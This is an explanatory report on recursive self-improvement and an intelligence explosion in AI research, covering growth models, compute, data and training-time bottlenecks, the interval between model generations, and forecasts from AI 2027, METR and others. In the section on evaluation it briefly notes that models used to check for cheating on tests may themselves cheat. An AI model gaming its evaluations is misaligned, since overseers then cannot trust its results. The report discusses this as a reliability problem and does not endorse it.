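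The jump to infinity is partly a result of the equation's form. When the rate of improvement is a fixed power of A, any power above 1 makes A infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that under other equations, such as dA/dt = A × log(A), progress accelerates forever but A is still finite at every date. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require a literal singularity, so evidence against a singularity is not evidence against very rapid progress.

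### Growing compute behind past gains

The most damaging objection to the estimates of r is that they come from years in which developers kept buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older architectures with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for all other changes.

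If that remainder was the only progress possible without more chips, dividing its growth rate by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research effort gives an r of about 0.1, and progress would fade quickly. That r is probably too low, because Tadepalli's figure comes mostly from the years since late 2022, when AI companies were hiring unusually fast. But r would reach 1 only if research effort had grown by no more than about 9% a year, and the field grew much faster than that.

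Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales and use an extreme case to illustrate the consequences:

capabilities = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms make models more capable. Once A reaches T, further algorithmic improvements have no effect until the company gets more chips. In that case, an automated workforce could make very fast progress for a while and then none.

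They reply that scaling up may itself have led developers to methods that need scale. Developers expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, as academic groups with little compute already do to some extent. This is plausible, and it makes the value of 0.1 too pessimistic as a forecast. But nobody has shown that there are enough such methods to sustain an explosion.

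### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Running these AI systems takes chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

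If the AI workforce grows 100-fold and the compute for experiments stays the same, each researcher has a hundredth as much compute. This does little harm if labour can replace compute, for example because the researchers design more informative experiments. But it stops the acceleration if research needs labour and compute in fixed proportion.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses variation in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate whether the two are substitutes or complements. Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, which considers the total compute for experiments, labour substitutes well for compute. The other version accounts for the size of the largest models by assuming that useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. In that version, labour and compute are complements,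 and a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible.

More efficient algorithms don't remove this second kind of bottleneck. Suppose a company can run ten useful experiments a month, each at a tenth of the scale of its largest training run. It then finds a way to halve the compute needed for any given model. If it uses the saving to train a frontier model that would previously have needed twice the compute, its experiments also have to double in effective size to stay at a tenth of that scale, so it can still run only ten a month.

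The two versions differ because they are based on different assumptions about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments, and better statistics on the same data won't settle which assumption is right. Researchers relying on small tests would have undervalued the transformer, which supports the pessimistic version. But developers already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and a large AI workforce might find better ways to do so. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but would provide much better evidence than anything available now.

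Long training runs could limit the pace too, even if a company has plenty of ideas to test.

### Data where results are hard to check

A shortage of data could hold back some abilities without stopping the software loop, because synthetic data is much more useful for coding than for fields such as biology.

The severity of the shortage would depend on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress seems to be a one-time gain, such as better filtering of pretraining text. Developers can keep building new tasks and graders for reinforcement learning for longer, and AI could do part of that work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study concluding that better algorithms mostly help models get more out of existing data, in which case a shortage would matter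 less.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a near-term acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely than a broad one. The software loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. AI could improve quickly at that, and at programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at jobs where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. The economy might then change much less than benchmark scores. But narrow progress could also spread, because a system that is very good at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of data in other fields.

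### How close current systems are

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if AI labour already grows in proportion to software quality. Before full automation, better software adds less research labour than that, so the loop can be too weak even when r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three steps, each with its own strength:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to software efficiency > 1

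One estimate puts the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, efficiency can keep growing at a constant rate only if research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. Each 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

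To estimate how much each point adds to researchers' productivity, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI did nothing for productivity at the start of that period and later made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the Mythos Preview poll, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The loop would then have had about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

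The true figure was probably lower, because the staff poll is likely to overstate the gain and labour is only part of research effort. By November, staff estimates had risen to about 12x, three times the poll's figure. At 15% per point, a threefold increase corresponds to about eight points. The leading models were gaining about 15 points a year even before the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so they probably gained more than eight points in those seven months. Even taken at face value, the new estimates don't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

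A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably while companies keep adding chips and people, but progress can't keep accelerating without them. The effect of each point is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

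The 15% threshold is very uncertain because it assumes that returns to research are close to 1. If they were 1.5, about 10% per point would be enough, and the staff estimates would put Anthropic close to the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying what to measure, which is how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by one point.

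### Loops that include hardware

These conditions apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. But AI can also help design chips, and the revenue from better models pays for more of them. Several feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can do so together.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and hardware research by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Progress would not accelerate if only one of them improved, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each kind of research speeds up by 1.1%, and progress accelerates.

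*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this argument to an economy with many fields of research. Its model has a technological loop, in which advances in one field make research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. In the model, hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

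The simulation shows that an explosion is possible even if r is somewhat below 1 for software. But the extra loops are much slower than the software loop because they depend on new chip factories and data centres. They are also easier to block. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

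## What sets the time between model versions

In the standard growth equation, better software enlarges the research workforce immediately. A real company has to build, train and test the better model before that model can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Epidemiologists use the same term for the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

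Generation time is easy to confuse with the release interval, but it can be longer. Suppose a company takes twelve months to develop a model and starts a new one every four months, so it also releases one every four months. The version released in January can only help to finish the ones due in May and September. The first model it can work on from the beginning comes out the following January, so the generation time is twelve months.

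The doubling time combines the length of the loop with the size of the improvement:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per loop)

A twelve-month loop that makes models four times as good on some measure has the same doubling time, six months, as a six-month loop that makes them twice as good. The doubling time can also fall without the loop getting faster. If successive six-month loops multiply the measure by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half.

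### Loops from seconds to decades

AI can improve several parts of the system that produces AI, and each part has its own generation time. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to a harness to decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips.

| What AI improves | Time to go around once | What stays the same meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
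| Harness, prompts and tools | Seconds to hours | The model's weights |
| Post-training | Less than a full retraining | The pretrained base model |
| Pretraining | Months | The stock of chips |
| Chip designs and data centres | Years | The way factories make chips |
| Chip manufacturing technology | Up to decades | The physical limits of computing |

A company can go around the shortest loop many times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly because the harness is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Better tools and instructions help a model use the abilities it has, but they don't change its weights.

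Weco's AIDE² is consistent with this. It tried a rewrite about every two hours. But in the few runs Weco could afford, an improved agent that took over the rewriting reached about the same grade as the human-built one.

A longer loop can make further gains possible in the shorter ones. A new pretrained model may be able to use tools that did not help the old one, which makes the harness worth rewriting again. Over several years, the gains from the short loops therefore depend partly on how often the longer loops produce something new.

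The hardware loops may be getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time for planning and building it. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion at the time of the estimate and had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

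AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than the supply of chips. By Todd's count, the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Companies can spend that revenue on more compute, but they have to wait for the chips and data centres to be built.

### From an idea to a release

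AI can shorten some stages of a model's development much more than others, and it already greatly speeds up the testing of ideas. An employee quoted by Anthropic says that people come up with the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Anthropic adds that this work now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. A small training run that needs two days on the available chips takes two days whether a person or an agent starts it. The agent saves time before and after the run, for instance by reading the results overnight and starting the next experiment.

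Faster debugging also shortens the schedule. If a fault like the one that crashed Anthropic's training jobs stopped a large training run, Claude's help would make the model ready about two days sooner.

The training run itself is harder to shorten, because engineers have already optimised its code. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is less than a day in a three-month run.

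Evaluating a model takes longer than the computation alone because people have to repair infrastructure and check suspicious successes, as in METR's time-horizon test. AI could do more of both jobs, but if the models that check for cheating also tend to cheat, faster evaluations may be less reliable.

A safety review can delay a model's release without delaying its use in developing the next model. Anthropic polled its research staff about their work with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and announced the model on April 7. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic did not release the model to the public even then. The model was already helping with research while the public had no access to it. A review lengthens the time between model versions only if it comes before the company's own researchers start using the model, or if it takes up people and chips needed for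 the next one.

The last stage, from a finished or nearly finished model to a product, can take months. A reader's comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives the dates for two OpenAI models. OpenAI previewed o1 on September 12, 2024 and released it twelve weeks later, on December 5. It previewed o3 on December 20 and released it almost seventeen weeks later, on April 16, 2025. The interval between the two models was therefore 99 days measured by preview and 132 days measured by release.

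Suppose a model takes twelve months: five for testing ideas, one for debugging, three for pretraining, two for post-training and one for evaluation and review. If AI makes testing and debugging five times as fast, those six months shrink to 1.2 and the whole schedule to 7.2. Pretraining's share of the schedule rises from a quarter to more than 40%. In practice, researchers test ideas for the next model while the current one trains, which makes the length of the training run matter even more. Once the testing takes less time than the run, speeding up the testing further doesn't bring the next model forward.

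### How long a training run should last

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release, and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). A longer run gets more compute out of the same chips, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

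Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that there is an economic limit to the length of a training run. A company that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms, so a very long run will lose to a shorter one that starts after it. They concluded that runs would probably stay below 14 to 15 months.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Fix the date on which the run has to finish. A run of length T must start T years before that date, with the technology available then. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the run achieves

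effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT)

The factor T represents the benefit of training for longer, and e^(−gT) represents the loss from starting with older technology. Their product is largest at T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35-fold, or about 4-fold combined. This makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best training length 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

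Epoch AI's central estimate of the limit on training run length has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training runs keep getting longer at the same rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs reach the limit, companies would need more chips to keep training compute growing at the old rate. They could build their clusters faster or spread a run over several of them.

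The limit also gets shorter when research speeds up. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the estimates Chan and colleagues use, the same formula gives a best length of about 5.6 months. If software then improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about 19 days. So a company in an intelligence explosion would have a strong reason to train for weeks instead of months.

A 19-day run, however, gets only about 7% of the raw compute of an 8.6-month run on the same chips, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference. The formula also assumes that a run keeps the technology it started with. Epoch AI thinks companies can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, which weakens the case for waiting. The formula also doesn't show how short a useful run can be.

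### Ways around long training runs

In a calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months, but the calculation leaves out training time. From the third doubling of software efficiency on, efficiency would more than double during a single three-month training run, so a new model would finish training with algorithms less than half as efficient as the latest ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would hold back progress.

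One way to shorten the time between model versions is to train faster. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a company can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to halve training time instead of training a smarter model.

Suppose that, without any retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but still happens. The delay is proportionally larger when acceleration is fast. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, with retraining it takes two doublings. Chan and colleagues use parameters that fall in between, at about 2.6 doublings, so retraining would add nearly 40%.

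This argument assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter. Forethought also simulated a more sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research just after a 100-day training run. Algorithms are by then improving about ten times as fast as today. In the central case, software efficiency goes to infinity after about 5 months if every improvement takes effect immediately. If the company has to keep retraining, it takes about 16 months, roughly three times as long. With a first run of 30 days, retraining only about doubles the time.

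The simulation with retraining starts slowly because the model's ability depends on all the training it has had, most of it with old algorithms. After 60 days, new training is four times as effective per unit of compute, but the model's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold. Forethought presents the work as a rough research note, and the infinite endpoint is just a convenient place to stop measuring time. The comparison still suggests that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing it, and that the delay depends a lot on how long training runs are when AI takes over the research.

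Both results also depend on shortening the training run. A company can split each batch of training data across more chips, but it has to update the weights after one batch before it starts the next, so at some point extra chips no longer shorten the run much. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training can't be split well enough across chips.

A company can also avoid pretraining for a while by post-training the same base model repeatedly. It can improve the harness, or reduce the compute needed to run the finished model so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. Forethought's simulation leaves out these gains, and if they are large enough, an intelligence explosion could be very fast without any retraining from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far post-training and more efficient training can go.

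### What the release dates show

The table lists releases and announcements of leading models since 2024. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the days for Anthropic's models in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the day for Gemini 3 Pro. For models from June 2026 onwards, the months come from the companies' own documents, which Chan and colleagues cite.

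| Date | Company | Model | Kind of version, judging by the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 | New generation |
| December 5, 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | New series |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Update |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | New generation |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | New generation |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | New generation |
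| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Update |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Update |
| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Update |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Update |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | New tier |
| April 16, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Update |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | New generation |
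| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Update |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | New generation |

The intervals between Anthropic's Opus models have shortened. Opus 4 came 14 months after Opus 3. Opus 4.5 came six months after Opus 4, with a smaller update, Opus 4.1, in between. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, and Opus 4.7 ten weeks after that.

But only the earliest interval is between generations, and the rest are between updates. Companies choose the names, which don't show whether a model is newly pretrained. Mythos Preview probably was, judging by its high price and a leak describing a new tier larger than Opus. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later, far too soon to be its successor. The two models came from overlapping projects, so the gap between them can't be used to estimate the time between generations.

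Smaller improvements per version can also explain much of the decrease in time between versions. At the rate of progress before Opus 4.5, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise about 18 points over a 14-month interval between versions. At the faster rate since then, they would rise about 5.5 points over a ten-week interval. The interval fell to about a sixth of its earlier length, while the rate of progress less than doubled.

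Even if the intervals between true generations had shortened, that would not prove that AI was improving itself. A company with more chips can run more projects at once, and one that relies more on reinforcement learning can update an existing model more often. Competition can also lead a company to release each improvement as soon as it is ready. Attributing shorter intervals to recursive self-improvement would require knowing how much of the reduction came from AI's own work and whether each new model saved more time than the one before.

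### Why a fixed loop never reaches infinity

In some versions of the growth equation, capability becomes infinite at a definite date, a result mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that the singularity depends on treating improvement as continuous.

A feedback loop with a delay builds up in steps. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back. A continuous equation is accurate enough for steps that short, but much less accurate when each step takes months.

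Suppose every loop takes six months and squares the measure of capability. Starting from 2, the measure goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, which would multiply the measure by the same number each time. But only a finite number of loops fit before any given date, and each produces a finite number, so capability never becomes infinite, however fast it grows.

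Growth can only reach infinity in finite time if the loops themselves keep getting shorter. Ord takes a simple example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

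2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling of computing speed has needed more labour and more capital than the last, and each new generation of chips has a minimum manufacturing time. Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow with scale. In Solomonoff's series, by contrast, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into four years.

Loops that shrink towards zero are not always enough. If they took 6 months, then 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 (six months divided by the number of the loop), the first hundred would take 31 months and the first thousand 45. The total grows slowly, but it has no limit, so infinitely many loops would take forever. Ord's theorem states exactly what a singularity requires:

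- The lengths of all the loops add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the loops add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. If every loop takes the same amount of time, no gain is large enough. But when the loops shorten fast enough, adding one point per loop is enough, because infinitely many loops add infinitely many points. Even shrinking gains can be enough, as long as their sum has no limit. If the percentage gain keeps halving from one machine to the next, the total gain is limited, however quickly the machines follow one another.

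How far the loop can shorten matters in practice for AI development. If a company starts with a six-month loop and each loop is 20% shorter than the last, its first eight loops take 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.3 months, or about 25 months in total. The ninth takes about one month. A company whose loop stayed at six months would complete four loops in those 25 months. If every loop doubled capability on some measure, the first company would reach 256 times its starting capability and the second 16 times.

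If the shortening continued forever, the first company would complete infinitely many loops within 30 months. But if training and testing always take at least one month, the loop can't get shorter than that. Once the loop reaches that limit, the company completes one a month. By the end of the fourth year it has completed 31 loops, compared with 8 for the company with the six-month loop. If each loop still doubles capability, growth is extremely fast, but the doubling time stays at one month instead of continuing to shrink.

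Ord considers a minimum generation time particularly likely and describes how an intelligence explosion might then unfold:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
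4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until it levels off.

The ceiling could come from the available chips or data, the limits of neural networks, or limits on intelligence itself. Ord assumes here that each loop improves capability by a constant factor, which nobody has established. The argument for a minimum time is stronger, because experiments, training and manufacturing all take time, and it seems implausible that AI could reduce all of these to almost nothing.

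Measurements taken early in an explosion can't show where it will end. In the example of the company with the shortening loop, the first 25 months are identical whether or not the loop has a one-month minimum. A minimum doesn't make the process safe or manageable. Ord notes that if AI only made progress ten times faster and then held it at that speed, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year.

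### Larger steps between releases

Faster research doesn't necessarily lead to more frequent releases. If training, evaluation and product launches still take as long as before, researchers will have more improvements ready when the next training run starts.

Suppose a company releases a model every six months and its training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Each model is then trained about 2.5 times as efficiently as the last. If research becomes three times as fast, efficiency doubles every 1.5 months, or four times between releases, so the gain per release rises to 16-fold even though the time between releases hasn't changed.

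Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6, not much less than the time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, yet the model was a jump in capability. Anthropic credited the jump to human research, but AI-driven progress could also produce bigger improvements between versions without making the interval much shorter.

A company can also choose between small, frequent updates and larger, less frequent ones. It might prefer small updates if competitors are close, or save its compute for a large training run if it expects a much better model to be worth the wait. It may also delay a model for safety reasons. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with either pattern, because it measures the gain per year, not the time between versions.

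## Forecasts of when and how fast

A forecast about recursive self-improvement can address when AI will take over AI research, how much progress will then speed up, or how long the faster pace will last. Someone who expects AI to do all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 might still expect the company's progress only to triple, because experiments and training runs need chips. They might also expect that speedup to fade after a year, once the easier ideas have run out. Most forecasters give dates, and very few say how long the speedup will last.

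The dates also depend on what counts as taking over. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses milestones that are quite far apart:

- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.
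- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Dates from trends and company plans

The simplest way to forecast a date is to extend a trend. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues extended the trend in METR's time horizon, which at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They tentatively conclude that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that last several months.

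Extrapolating the growth in models' time horizons gives a rough check on the date. The best models now have a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, which is 3.7 doublings away. That would take a little over a year if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest data, and a little over two years at the old rate.

An AI with a benchmark horizon of three months could not necessarily run a three-month project at OpenAI, where agents still fail to finish most two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But if the horizon on real research were 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, as Naam estimated for OpenAI, exponential growth would close the gap in about five more doublings, or a year and a half. The forecast depends much more on whether the trend continues than on the size of this gap.

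Company targets are partly plans and partly predictions. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The news digest The Gentle Light reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the 2028 target as an internal goal that the company might miss. OpenAI says it now has the intern, but it judged this itself, using a definition that lets people direct the work. The 2028 target will be a better test if the company says beforehand what would count as meeting it.

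Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to check and gave it a probability of about 6%. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build a chain of successors without human involvement, but might be able to in the near future (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

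### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started writing. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is useful even if the hypothesis is unlikely.

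The AI 2027 scenario includes numerical predictions that can be compared with actual progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%.

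Some of the story's other predictions failed. In the story, the Chinese government was consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The story's leading company was also secure against major criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. The group doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic deserves that security rating, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents.

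Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecasts have moved much more than the scenario's dates. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because new models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

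This second change shows the weakness of using time horizons to date an automated coder, since nobody knows what horizon one would need. In August, the group therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

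months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives about May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, near the top of the range the group takes from METR's second developer trial, the same formula would give spring 2029. Anthropic's staff put the uplift at about 4 in spring 2026. Starting from that estimate, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, the formula gives around the beginning of 2027. Uncertainty about today's uplift and its growth therefore shifts the date by more than two years.

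All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views.

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic overturned these forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. That same month, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35%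 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
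| Extending the automation of tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Only the full model accounts for AI speeding up its own development further, so the other dates could be too late. But the full model gives a later date if it must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. The methods also aren't independent, because they rely heavily on data from a single company.

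The model gave the measurement a probability below 4%, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model, rather than the measurement, was wrong. They may well be right, since Anthropic's own figures on automation also rose quickly between March and August. But METR's range for the total acceleration went as low as 1.3, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so moving the central date by a year or more requires a lot of trust in METR's judgment. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly because they considered it urgent, and they warned that it might contain errors.

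### How much faster, and for how long

Far fewer forecasters have quantified the speed-up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

The most careful attempt to estimate the probability of such an acceleration is a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting on general questions. They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times as fast. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among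 superforecasters.

METR then asked what participants would predict if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%, so most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. Experts put its probability above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

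With only 18 participants, some of whose estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, the exact percentages mean little. The study also dates from August 2025, and the threshold now looks closer. On Epoch AI's index, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 a year on the company's own version of the index. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic is improving more than three times as fast as the industry did then. METR's lower estimate, which includes all developers, would put the industry's speedup slightly below threefold. But the pace would have to last two years to count, and about half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) came in 2024, before AI did much of the research. The threefold acceleration could therefore happen without AI causing most of it.

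Chan and colleagues don't predict how long the tenfold pace in their calculation would last, but they note that physical limits must eventually end the acceleration.

The closest thing to a forecast of duration is the AI Futures Project's estimate of the time from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at everything. In August, the project began to simulate the training of each new model, which made very fast transitions less likely. Halstead, one of its forecasters, also adjusted the results by hand, based on sensible guesses. These adjustments made the transition take at least six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unknown delays in research, and capped many transitions at two, five or ten years, because AI would speed up chip production.

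### A split between companies and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research, but their predictions diverged after that.

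Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Limited compute came up in 11 interviews and limited data in 5. In 15 interviews, the researcher distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

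One PhD student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which makes this skill hard to train. Others thought that AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to pick out the good ones. Either way, a company could automate almost all of its experiments while human judgment still limited its progress.

The split between institutions has at least two explanations. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. But companies also have to impress investors, and they attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Academics described a culture in which taking an intelligence explosion seriously can damage a reputation. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons people give than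 of how many researchers hold each view.

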